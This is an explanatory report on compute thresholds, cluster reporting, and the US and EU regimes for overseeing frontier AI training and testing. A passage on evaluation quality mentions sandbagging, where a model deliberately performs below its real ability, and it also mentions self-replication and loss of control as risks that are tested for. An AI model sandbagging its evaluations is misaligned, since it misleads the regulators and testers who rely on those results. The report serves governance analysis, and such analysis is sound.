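# Overseeing the largest AI training clusters: compute thresholds, inspections, pre-deployment testing and safety audits

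## How a compute threshold singles out a few training clusters

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the amount of arithmetic that goes into an AI model. Developers train models on specialised chips, and the most capable models take far more arithmetic than the rest. A company whose model or machines exceed the threshold takes on duties that its smaller competitors do not have. It may have to notify a government, hand over a model for testing before release, or let outside auditors examine its safety practices. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold of 10^25. Some proposals would also put inspectors inside the largest data centres.

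These rules are meant to address abilities that models may acquire as developers scale them up, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon or carrying out a catastrophic cyberattack. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay on the AI policy news site Transformer, calls these "anticipated" risks and argues that they will probably appear first in models trained with unprecedented computing power. If that is right, a government can watch a few developers closely and leave everyone else alone. A general slowdown would instead limit the pace of all frontier AI development, whatever tests of particular models showed.

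### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of operations that chips carry out to train one model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is easy to confuse with operations per second, which measures the speed of the hardware. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance to the car's speed. Rules about models use total operations, while rules about data centres usually use operations per second.

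In a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate the total from four quantities that any large developer tracks:

**training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training**

Chips are commonly compared with Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of close to 10^15 operations per second for the 16-bit numbers that developers mostly use in training. No cluster sustains that peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for the result of an earlier calculation. Language models typically train at 20% to 60% of it. A leading developer's training run usually lasts two to four months.

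A training cluster is a set of chips networked so that they can train one model together. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak performs 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 operations takes 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days. A run of 10^26 takes about 29 days, and a run of 10^27 about 290. The table shows the same calculation for the 16,384 H100s on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, and for a site with the computing power of 1.1 million H100s.

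| Cluster, at 40% of peak speed | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 H100s | 18 days | 177 days | 4.8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 2.9 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| Equivalent of 1.1 million H100s | 6.3 hours | 2.6 days | 26 days |

A training run of ordinary length on the middle cluster takes between 2 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 operations. Its owner would routinely cross a threshold of 10^26 but would need most of a year to reach 10^27. That cluster was the largest in the world not long ago. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and hardware, estimates that the largest cluster had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, and projected that a site called Colossus 2 would have 1.1 million from July 2026. The record size has doubled every seven months.

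A compute threshold fixed in law therefore covers more models each year. Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP by about mid-2025. Only two of them, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had a numerical estimate above 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A regulator that wants to keep overseeing only a few developers will have to raise the threshold. Otherwise, it will need enough staff to oversee many.

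The formula's result is only as accurate as its inputs. If the 100,000 chips run at 20% of their peak speed, the 29-day run takes 58 days; at 60% it takes 19. Training with 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the peak speed. The result can be checked against a second estimate, based on the size of the model and the amount of training data. Processing one token (a word or a fragment of one) during training takes about six operations for each active parameter (parameters are the numbers the model adjusts as it learns), so training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, this shortcut gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both the chip-based and the parameter-based figures, because a wide gap between them could point to a false declaration.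 They would choose the chip-based figure if a regulator had to pick one, because it reveals less about a model's design and data.

Deciding which operations to count toward the total is harder. After the main run, which developers call pre-training, they refine the model with further training, often many times. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) would leave this later training out because it usually came to around 1% of pre-training compute and recounting it for every new version would be a burden for little gain. The EU's Act includes it, along with the compute used to generate artificial training data. The choice has come to matter more since 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, devoted about 20% of the compute for its R1 model to later training. Even 20% is small next to the tenfold gap between the American and European thresholds, but the effect on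 the total would be large if developers came to use most of their compute for later training.

### A line on the model, the cluster or the company

A legislature can attach duties to the compute used to train a model, the capacity of a cluster, or a developer's revenue or spending. This choice determines who falls outside the rules.

A threshold on training compute applies wherever the developer trained the model, whether in one building, in several, or on rented chips abroad. It does not cover a company that owns many chips but uses them only to answer customers' questions. The rule depends on honest declaration or access to records, because outsiders cannot see when the total passes 10^26. It also misses models that are dangerous for reasons other than size. Specialised biology tools generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, as Heim and Koessler note.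 Better algorithms also steadily reduce the compute that a general model needs to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold comes to miss models as capable as some that it once caught. A developer might also train several models just under the threshold and combine their outputs, one of the evasions that Pistillo and colleagues discuss.

A threshold on cluster capacity applies before any training begins, and it covers sites large enough to photograph from orbit. A regulator can set it high enough to cover only a few of them. Epoch AI estimates that more than twenty sites had the computing power of at least 100,000 H100s at the end of May 2026. A threshold of 500,000 H100s would have meant visiting only four: Meta's Prometheus, the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, Colossus 2, and OpenAI's site in Abilene.

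A training cluster is not the same as a data centre. A data centre, as Epoch AI counts them, can be a group of buildings several kilometres apart, with or without a shared network. Epoch AI warns in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that a site can run many jobs at once or divide its chips among several users. It also thinks that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. A rule based on capacity would therefore cover operators who train nothing of concern, unless it also depended on how the chips were used.

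The same rule would miss a developer that trains for longer on fewer chips. At 40% of peak, 20,000 H100s reach 10^26 operations in about 145 days, which is longer than usual but well within a year. A developer could also spread one run over several smaller sites. A threshold set to catch the leaders may also miss rivals with less hardware. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. There is no full public map of AI computing sites either. The 86 sites that Epoch AI tracked in September 2026 held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, so more than half was elsewhere.

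A revenue or spending threshold applies to a company, so it can cover everything the company does, including models that it uses internally and never sells. It also needs no revision when training methods change. But revenue is a poor early warning, because a well-funded newcomer can train a frontier model before it has sold anything, and a state laboratory may have no revenue. A large retailer or bank would also meet a revenue threshold even if its models were modest. Transformer objects that measures such as spending and user numbers correlate less well with a model's performance than training compute does, and that many of them become available only after release, when it may be too late.

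Spending on computing power is the better of the two financial measures, because a developer commits the money before it trains. The sums now separate the leading companies from almost everyone else. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A spending threshold that looked high in 2023 would look low today, so this trigger needs updating too.

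Legislators can combine a compute threshold with other conditions. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. The second condition would have kept the bill from reaching smaller developers as chips became cheaper. A law that requires both conditions covers fewer models than a law with only one, and a law that accepts either condition covers more.

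### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that other measures track risk more closely than training compute, but argue that compute lets a regulator pick out models easily and early. It is a single number that a developer can calculate from the plan for the training run. A model cannot be tested for dangerous capabilities before it is trained, and it has no user numbers until it is released. Some researchers favour "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for improvements in algorithms, but they have not agreed on how to calculate it.

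A frontier run ties up tens of thousands of chips for weeks, so developers estimate how long they will need the chips before committing them. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that the model will pass the threshold. That gives a government some notice, and it lets the developer take precautions before the model exists, such as strengthening computer security to prevent its theft.

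A compute threshold is also harder to game than a benchmark score. With a given algorithm, a developer who cuts training compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker, and presumably less dangerous, model. A developer can manipulate a benchmark score by choosing which tests to run or by building a model that does badly on them despite having the underlying ability.

Cost keeps the number of covered developers small. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing power for a 10^26 run costs about $70 million, and for a 10^25 run about $7 million, assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic. The worked example above gives a higher figure for 10^26 operations, which take about 69 million chip-hours at 40% of peak and so cost $125 million at the same rental price. Neither figure for a 10^26 run includes staff or the experiments that precede the final run. Either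 amount would deter a university or a small company, but $125 million is little more than 1% of what Anthropic spends on compute in a quarter. The amount of computation that a dollar buys has also doubled roughly every two years, so cost is a weaker reason to expect few companies above the threshold five years after a legislature sets it.

A compute threshold is also attractive because computing power is physical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas chips sit in buildings and a government can restrict who gets them. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. This matters mostly for enforcement, because a government that can find the chips and deny them to a developer that breaks the rules has leverage over the developer that it could not get from a rule about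 data or code.

Outsiders can verify training compute if they have a right to see the records, which has to come from a law or a contract. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they hold records from which a regulator could reconstruct a run. Without such records, estimates are loose. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring a model's compute from its benchmark scores, the results were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it could not confidently place a further 22 models below 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and colleagues add that the industry has no standard for measuring and reporting training compute.

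The main limitation of a compute threshold, as its advocates openly acknowledge, is that training compute predicts risk only roughly. The argument for a threshold depends on scaling laws, the statistical regularities that link training compute to a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its data. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler regard none of these links as perfect and conclude that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Some capabilities seem to arrive in jumps, and the risk from a given capability depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Pistillo and colleagues largely agree and would treat the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

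### From the filter to the examination

Those concessions lead to a two-stage system. A government uses compute to choose which developers and models to examine, then uses the examination to decide what restrictions to impose. In the plainest version, from Transformer, every model above the compute threshold is tested for dangerous capabilities and restricted only on the basis of its results. A developer whose very large model proved harmless would pay for some tests and paperwork and could then release it.

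Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less final requirements. They find the same pattern in other fields, where crossing a threshold leads to further assessment but does not establish that anything is wrong. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carries out a full assessment of ecological risk only if it does. The EU requires an online platform to assess the risks it poses to society once it has 45 million monthly users in the Union.

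Some precautions are needed before the second stage, because a dangerous model could be stolen during training, before tests show that it is dangerous. Heim and Koessler would therefore have the threshold itself trigger a few protective measures, above all security, provided that the developer can drop them if the model turns out not to need them. The EU's AI Act similarly lets a developer try to show that a model poses no systemic risk even though its training used more than 10^25 operations.

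Examiners can clear a harmless model that crosses the threshold, after spending some time and money, but they do not examine a dangerous one that falls below it. This is a reason to set the threshold lower than if crossing it led directly to a ban. How low it can go depends on how many models examiners can handle. Erben and colleagues suggest using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. According to Transformer, dropping the threshold and testing every model would mean thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no such risk, and costs that many start-ups could not afford.

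Oversight then depends on the quality of the tests, where the evidence is less reassuring. A tester who gets a model to produce a working cyberattack has shown that it can, but one who fails may only have asked in the wrong way. Small changes in wording can change a model's answers a lot, later refinements can bring out abilities that an early test missed, and a model may perform below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Finding a dangerous ability is therefore stronger evidence than not finding one, so a regulator who approves a model because it passed its tests is relying on the weaker evidence.

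Examination is also a loose word for three different jobs, which call for different skills and different kinds of access.

A **test** shows what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. The tester works with the model itself and needs experts in fields such as biology or computer security to judge the output. Pre-deployment testing takes place before the developer releases the model or puts it to use.

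An **audit** checks whether a developer's practices and claims meet a stated standard. The auditor reads documents, interviews staff and checks records. If a company has promised to test whether each model can help with biological weapons and to keep the model's weights (the trained parameters) on secured machines, an auditor can establish whether it did both. The auditor assesses the quality of those tests only if the standard covers it.

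An **inspection** is a check of what hardware is in a data centre and what workload the chips are running, such as training a new model or answering users of an old one. Inspectors may visit or rely on continuous monitoring. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting meters that could report the chips' power use and the traffic between chips, but would not reveal the content of the computation.

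Inspection matters most where a developer has something to hide, because tests and audits start from a model or practice that the examiner already knows about. Erben and colleagues distinguish checking the size of a declared training run from finding an undeclared one. The two compute formulas and a cloud provider's records may be enough to check a declared run. To find undeclared runs, they suggest a register of large clusters and their owners, identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power, scrutiny of any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, and protection for whistleblowers. They doubt that comprehensive verification is feasible without new legal powers or international agreements.

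## The US reporting rule of 2023, which covered clusters as well as models

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long order on AI policy. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to make companies report on their largest models and also on the machines that could train them. Commerce had 90 days to begin and could later set its own technical thresholds. Until it did so, three thresholds in the order applied, which the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, sets out:

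- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- a model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
- a computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second and networking faster than 100 gigabits (100 billion bits) per second.

The networking condition distinguished a training cluster from a building full of unrelated servers. Chips that train one model together constantly exchange intermediate results, and slow links leave them idle. Machines counted as connected even if data had to pass between them through other machines.

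### Why the order covered machines

A rule limited to finished models would have produced almost no reports at first. In April 2024, Lennart Heim found in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* that no publicly known model had passed 10^26 operations and only one appeared to have passed the biological threshold. Commerce acknowledged in the Federal Register (2024) that the order's lowest threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The order therefore also covered hardware and companies that showed an intent to develop a model above the thresholds.

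The owner of a cluster knows its size before anyone has trained a model on it. By requiring a report on the cluster, a government can learn who has the capacity for a very large training run, and where, before there is a model to test or steal. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes the purpose as preventing a frontier training run that the government had neither detected nor authorised. Belfield adds that until shortly before then, governments learned of a new frontier model only when its developer announced it or chose to tell them in advance.

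The duty to report models fell on companies, but the duty to report large clusters fell on any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed one. A cluster's owner and the developer training models on it are often separate firms, as at the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Commerce could then have checked two reports about one site against each other. If a cloud company declared a cluster big enough for a frontier run and its main customer declared no run, officials could have asked what the chips were being used for. They could not have learned this from the cluster report alone, because it covered capacity and not use.

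### How the cluster threshold relates to the model threshold

The model threshold is a total number of operations, while the cluster threshold is a speed in operations per second, and the standard compute formula relates the two. A January 2024 news report, Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, confused them and gave the model threshold as 10^26 operations per second, a million times the cluster threshold.

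A cluster exactly at the threshold is about as fast as 100,000 H100s. At 40% of its peak speed, it reaches 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Epoch AI estimates that the world's largest cluster was only about that size in September 2024, almost a year after Biden signed the order.

The cluster threshold was therefore quite high compared with the model threshold. A developer willing to train for four months could reach 10^26 operations with about 24,000 H100s, less than a quarter of the number that would have made the cluster reportable. The developer would have had to report the training run but not the cluster. To cover every cluster able to reach 10^26 operations in four months, the government would have needed a threshold of about 2.4 × 10^19 operations per second.

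The gap was much wider for biological models. At the same 40% utilization, a thousand H100s perform 10^23 operations in under three days, for about $125,000 at the rental price of $1.80 an hour used earlier. A university laboratory might afford that. The government could not have learned of such a training run from cluster reports, so it depended entirely on the developer to disclose the run.

The order also covered both integer and floating-point operations without specifying a number format. At their faster 8-bit speed, about 50,000 H100s would have reached the cluster threshold. Commerce's later proposal clarified that a multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations, and that the peak speed excluded any gain from "sparsity", a shortcut in which chips skip some of the zeros in a calculation.

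### What companies had to report

Developers had to describe their current and planned training, including how they protected the process against sophisticated attackers. They also had to say who owned and held the model's weights, and what physical and computer security protected them. Cluster owners had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

Developers also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its flaws, and any steps they had taken in response. The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance for these tests. Until that guidance existed, reports had to include any tests on four subjects: whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop or obtain, whether it could find and exploit software flaws, whether it could be used to influence events, and whether it could copy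 or spread itself. During that period, the duty covered only tests the company had conducted, so a developer that had run none would have had no results to report.

Section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to approve, delay or forbid a training run, which its legal basis helps explain. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, describes as a Cold War-era law giving the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, he used Title VII, which lets the government gather information, whereas the Act's main powers of compulsion are in Title I.

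Commerce therefore had to justify the reports as a study of the defence industry. It argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and security software would need advanced models, so the government had to know which American companies could supply them and whether the models were reliable and secure. It also wanted to prepare for adversaries using similar models to develop weapons. This argument supports collecting a list of clusters and their owners fairly well. It supports reporting on safety testing in general less well, although Commerce pointed out that an unreliable model in a military product could get people killed.

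A separate part of Section 4.2 required Commerce to propose rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. It relied on a different law, which covers economic emergencies.

### From one survey to quarterly reports

Commerce sent its first mandatory survey to companies on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. The same day Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told an audience at Stanford that companies would have to "share with us every time they train a new large language model". Her description was broader than the order, which covered only models above the thresholds. Raimondo did not say what the government might do with the information.

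In September 2024 Commerce proposed to turn the survey into a regular requirement. Each January, April, July and October, a company would email a notice listing any training run above 10^26 operations and any large cluster that it had under way or planned for the next six months. Commerce would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete reply and seven to answer follow-up questions. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

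The proposal also changed what counted:

| | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Same threshold, in a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
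| Cluster networking | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single data centre | No such condition |

Dropping the single-site condition would have let Commerce treat several connected buildings as one cluster, which matters now that the largest sites spread over kilometres. But the higher networking speed threshold would have excluded sites with slower links.

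A fast training run could start and finish between quarterly notices. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s decided on 16 April to start training at once. It could finish a run of 10^26 operations two months before its next notice was due on 15 July. The duty to report clusters would have partly compensated for this, because assembling that many chips normally takes longer than a quarter and the company would probably have declared them already. Commerce would then have known that the company could carry out such a run, but not that it had started one.

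Two comments on the proposal concerned what might go unreported. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked in *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that companies disclose unforeseen behaviour in a model within a week of discovering it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that company staff and third parties also be able to report voluntarily. This would have given Commerce a source of information besides the company's own filing.

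### Self-reported figures and a light burden

Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It expected the new reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. Computing power for one run of 10^26 operations costs on the order of $100 million, so the paperwork would have been a trivial expense. The Act also required Commerce to keep the answers confidential, unless the president decided that withholding them would harm national defence.

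Stanford Emerging Technology Review reported that Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called the requirement proportionate when Raimondo announced the survey. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed it but thought much more was needed. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cautioned that a model can be dangerous without passing a compute threshold.

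The burden was light partly because nobody had to check the companies' figures on site. Neither the order nor the proposed rule provided for visits to data centres. Commerce had a legal basis for them, since the passage of the Defense Production Act that it quoted in the Federal Register allows inspection of a person's "premises or property" as well as books and records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, concludes that the order showed compute reporting to be administratively workable, but that the accuracy of the reports remains untested against anyone trying to evade the requirement.

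Some of the information companies had to report is easier to check than the rest. A site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, and a government could compare its declared size with satellite images, power supply and chip sales. Commerce could have checked the compute used in a training run by requesting a cloud provider's billing records. Honest errors in either figure are also a minor problem, since a developer planning to use several times 10^26 operations will know it is over the threshold even if its estimate is off by half. The results of safety tests are much harder to confirm from outside. A company that ran a weak test, or described a worrying result in mild terms, could have filed a report that looked complete.

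The government could reasonably accept unchecked reports when it used them only for information. Companies had little to lose by telling the truth, because reporting a large number led to nothing worse than more questions. If the government used the same reports to decide whether a company could train or release a model, companies would have a reason to understate their compute and their test results. The government would then need some way to check the reports, including on-site inspection.

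### Revocation and the rules now in force

Companies responded while the order was in force. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers and Cloud Computing*, a law firm's briefing, says Commerce had already collected initial survey answers from major AI developers and compute providers. The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) says companies had reported their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large clusters they possessed. The department did not name the companies or say how many clusters they had declared, so outsiders cannot judge how complete the reports were.

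President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, when Commerce's quarterly reporting rule was still a proposal. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it stifled innovation, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden Era AI Executive Order*. The revoking order, The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), also required two of the president's policy advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

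Trump's action removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act. A later president could probably order a similar survey without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act, which is temporary.

No federal rule in force in December 2026 appears to require companies to register a training cluster in the United States. The Congressional Research Service describes a federal approach consisting of a newer executive order on securing the deployment of frontier models, voluntary testing agreements with some developers, and bills that would make testing compulsory. State laws passed since 2025 apply to developers and models. Commerce issued a rule on AI hardware in November 2026, but it concerns foreign access. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says the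 rule is meant to stop buyers from getting around export restrictions by using chips remotely through data centres in third countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries.

The closest thing to a domestic register now before Congress is an environmental bill from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer. It would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). These reports could help officials find large sites, but they would not show whether a site's chips were training a frontier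 model.

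## The European Union's duties for models above 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act is the most comprehensive compute-threshold regime in force, though it sets no threshold for clusters. It became law in August 2024, and its duties for developers of large models began a year later. The Act requires developers to test their most capable models and reduce the risks, whereas the American order mainly required them to report information. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. It can run its own tests, fine developers and take models off the European market.

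### Two tiers of general-purpose model

The rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and are built into other companies' products. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Computing power for a run of that size costs about $125,000 at the rental price used earlier, so this lower tier can include quite small developers. The upper tier, for models "with systemic risk", normally starts at 10^25 operations, a hundred times as many.

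| | General-purpose models | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^23 operations, as a rough indicator | Above 10^25 operations, as a legal presumption |
| Duties | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data | All of these, plus notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity |
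| Free and open-source models | Exempt from most of the documentation duties | No exemption |

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely through the products built on them, harming public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A specialised biology model, however dangerous, belongs in neither tier because it is not general enough. The American order had a separate threshold for such models.

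The duties fall on the "provider", the company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company is based. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. DeepSeek's later training for R1 used about a quarter of the compute of the training before it, so another company could have done the same work on DeepSeek's model without taking on a provider's duties.

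### How a model enters and leaves the upper tier

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission interprets as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. According to Recital 112, part of the Act's preamble, the trigger is early because developers plan large training runs and allocate the computing power well in advance. If they typically know one to three weeks before the final run starts, as Erben, Negele and colleagues suggest, the deadline falls between a week before the start and a week after it. A cluster of 100,000 H100s passes 10^25 operations in 2.9 days, so a notice sent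 on the deadline could reach the Commission after the model had crossed the threshold, though still long before the end of a typical frontier run.

When a developer notifies the Commission, Article 52 lets it argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The developer has to prove this. The duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, and they end only if the Commission accepts the argument and tells the developer so. These exceptions may become more common as the leading developers move to 10^26 operations and beyond, because the developer of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 will have a better case that it does not match the most advanced models.

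The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier when its compute is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the compute used. This power partly addresses the objection that a fixed threshold misses efficient models as algorithms improve, but it depends on somebody noticing such a model. After designation, the developer must wait six months before requesting a reassessment, and the request must give new reasons.

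The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Act requires the Commission to make such changes when they are necessary to reflect the state of the art, and Recital 111 also calls for benchmarks to supplement the compute figure. The threshold was still 10^25 in the text in force on 27 July 2026, and whether that remains the right number is disputed.

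The Commission must publish a list of upper-tier models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Its account of the first year, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, mentions the duty to notify but does not give the number of models notified. Epoch AI's count of 33 models above 10^25 operations by about mid-2025 is a poor substitute for that number, because the Act gives providers of models on the European market before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

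### Four duties and a code for carrying them out

Article 55 adds four duties for the upper tier:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools, including red-team tests;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that could arise from the model's development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, with possible remedies, "without undue delay";
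- protect both the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties leave many details open, such as how much testing is enough and how many days count as an undue delay. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in many of these details. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the upper tier.

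A developer following that chapter first writes a framework describing how it will look for systemic risks and how much risk it will accept. It must finalize this framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. It then runs lighter tests at set points during development. Before release, it does a full assessment covering at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable under its own criteria. By the time of release, it must normally send the AI Office a report on the model with the results and the reasoning behind its decision.

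After release, the developer monitors how people use the model and updates the report when the risks change. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A company has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health.

Commitment 8 of the Code also governs who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this commitment. A developer must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because safety testers compete with product teams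 for chips. The report focuses on how the jobs are assigned because, by its account, this is where clarification is most needed, more than a year after the Code appeared.

The developer sends the AI Office its framework and model report but does not need approval of either before release. The developer also chooses the level of acceptable risk, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has passed. If the Office disagrees, it has to use the enforcement powers described below. In this respect the regime is more like an audit with a right to intervene than a licence.

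Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the Commission. The early signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary. It gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but does not create a legal presumption that the company complies. A company that does not sign has the same duties and must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

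### The complaint about burden

When Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, publicly objected that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The same month, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules would hold back European firms.

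The European Commission says the upper tier affects only "a handful" of companies (*General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). It also notes that the one-third rule exempts most companies that adapt existing models. In the first year, the Commission treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, provided they were working towards full compliance.

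In July 2026 the EU agreed to delay a different part of the Act when it adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postpones the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as remote biometric identification, to December 2027 or August 2028. According to its preamble, compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national authorities were late. The Omnibus did not change the upper-tier duties, the powers over models or their starting dates. The reason for the delay applies less to these rules, since developers already had a code to follow and deal with one central office.

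The reply about numbers is persuasive when applied to start-ups that build on other companies' models, but it gets weaker each year the threshold stays the same. At the rental price used earlier, 10^25 operations cost about $12.5 million, which many well-funded companies can afford. If more than 100 models pass the threshold by the end of 2028, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts, the tier will include developers well behind the frontier, and the exception for harmless models will have to cover many more of them.

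### From questions to withdrawal

The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff and a developer discuss the developer's practices. When those are not enough, the Act gives the Office stronger powers.

The AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer under Article 91. Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model if the answers do not settle whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. In either case, it must first consult a board of member-state representatives. The Act mentions access through programming interfaces, which let a tester query a model from outside, and access to source code.

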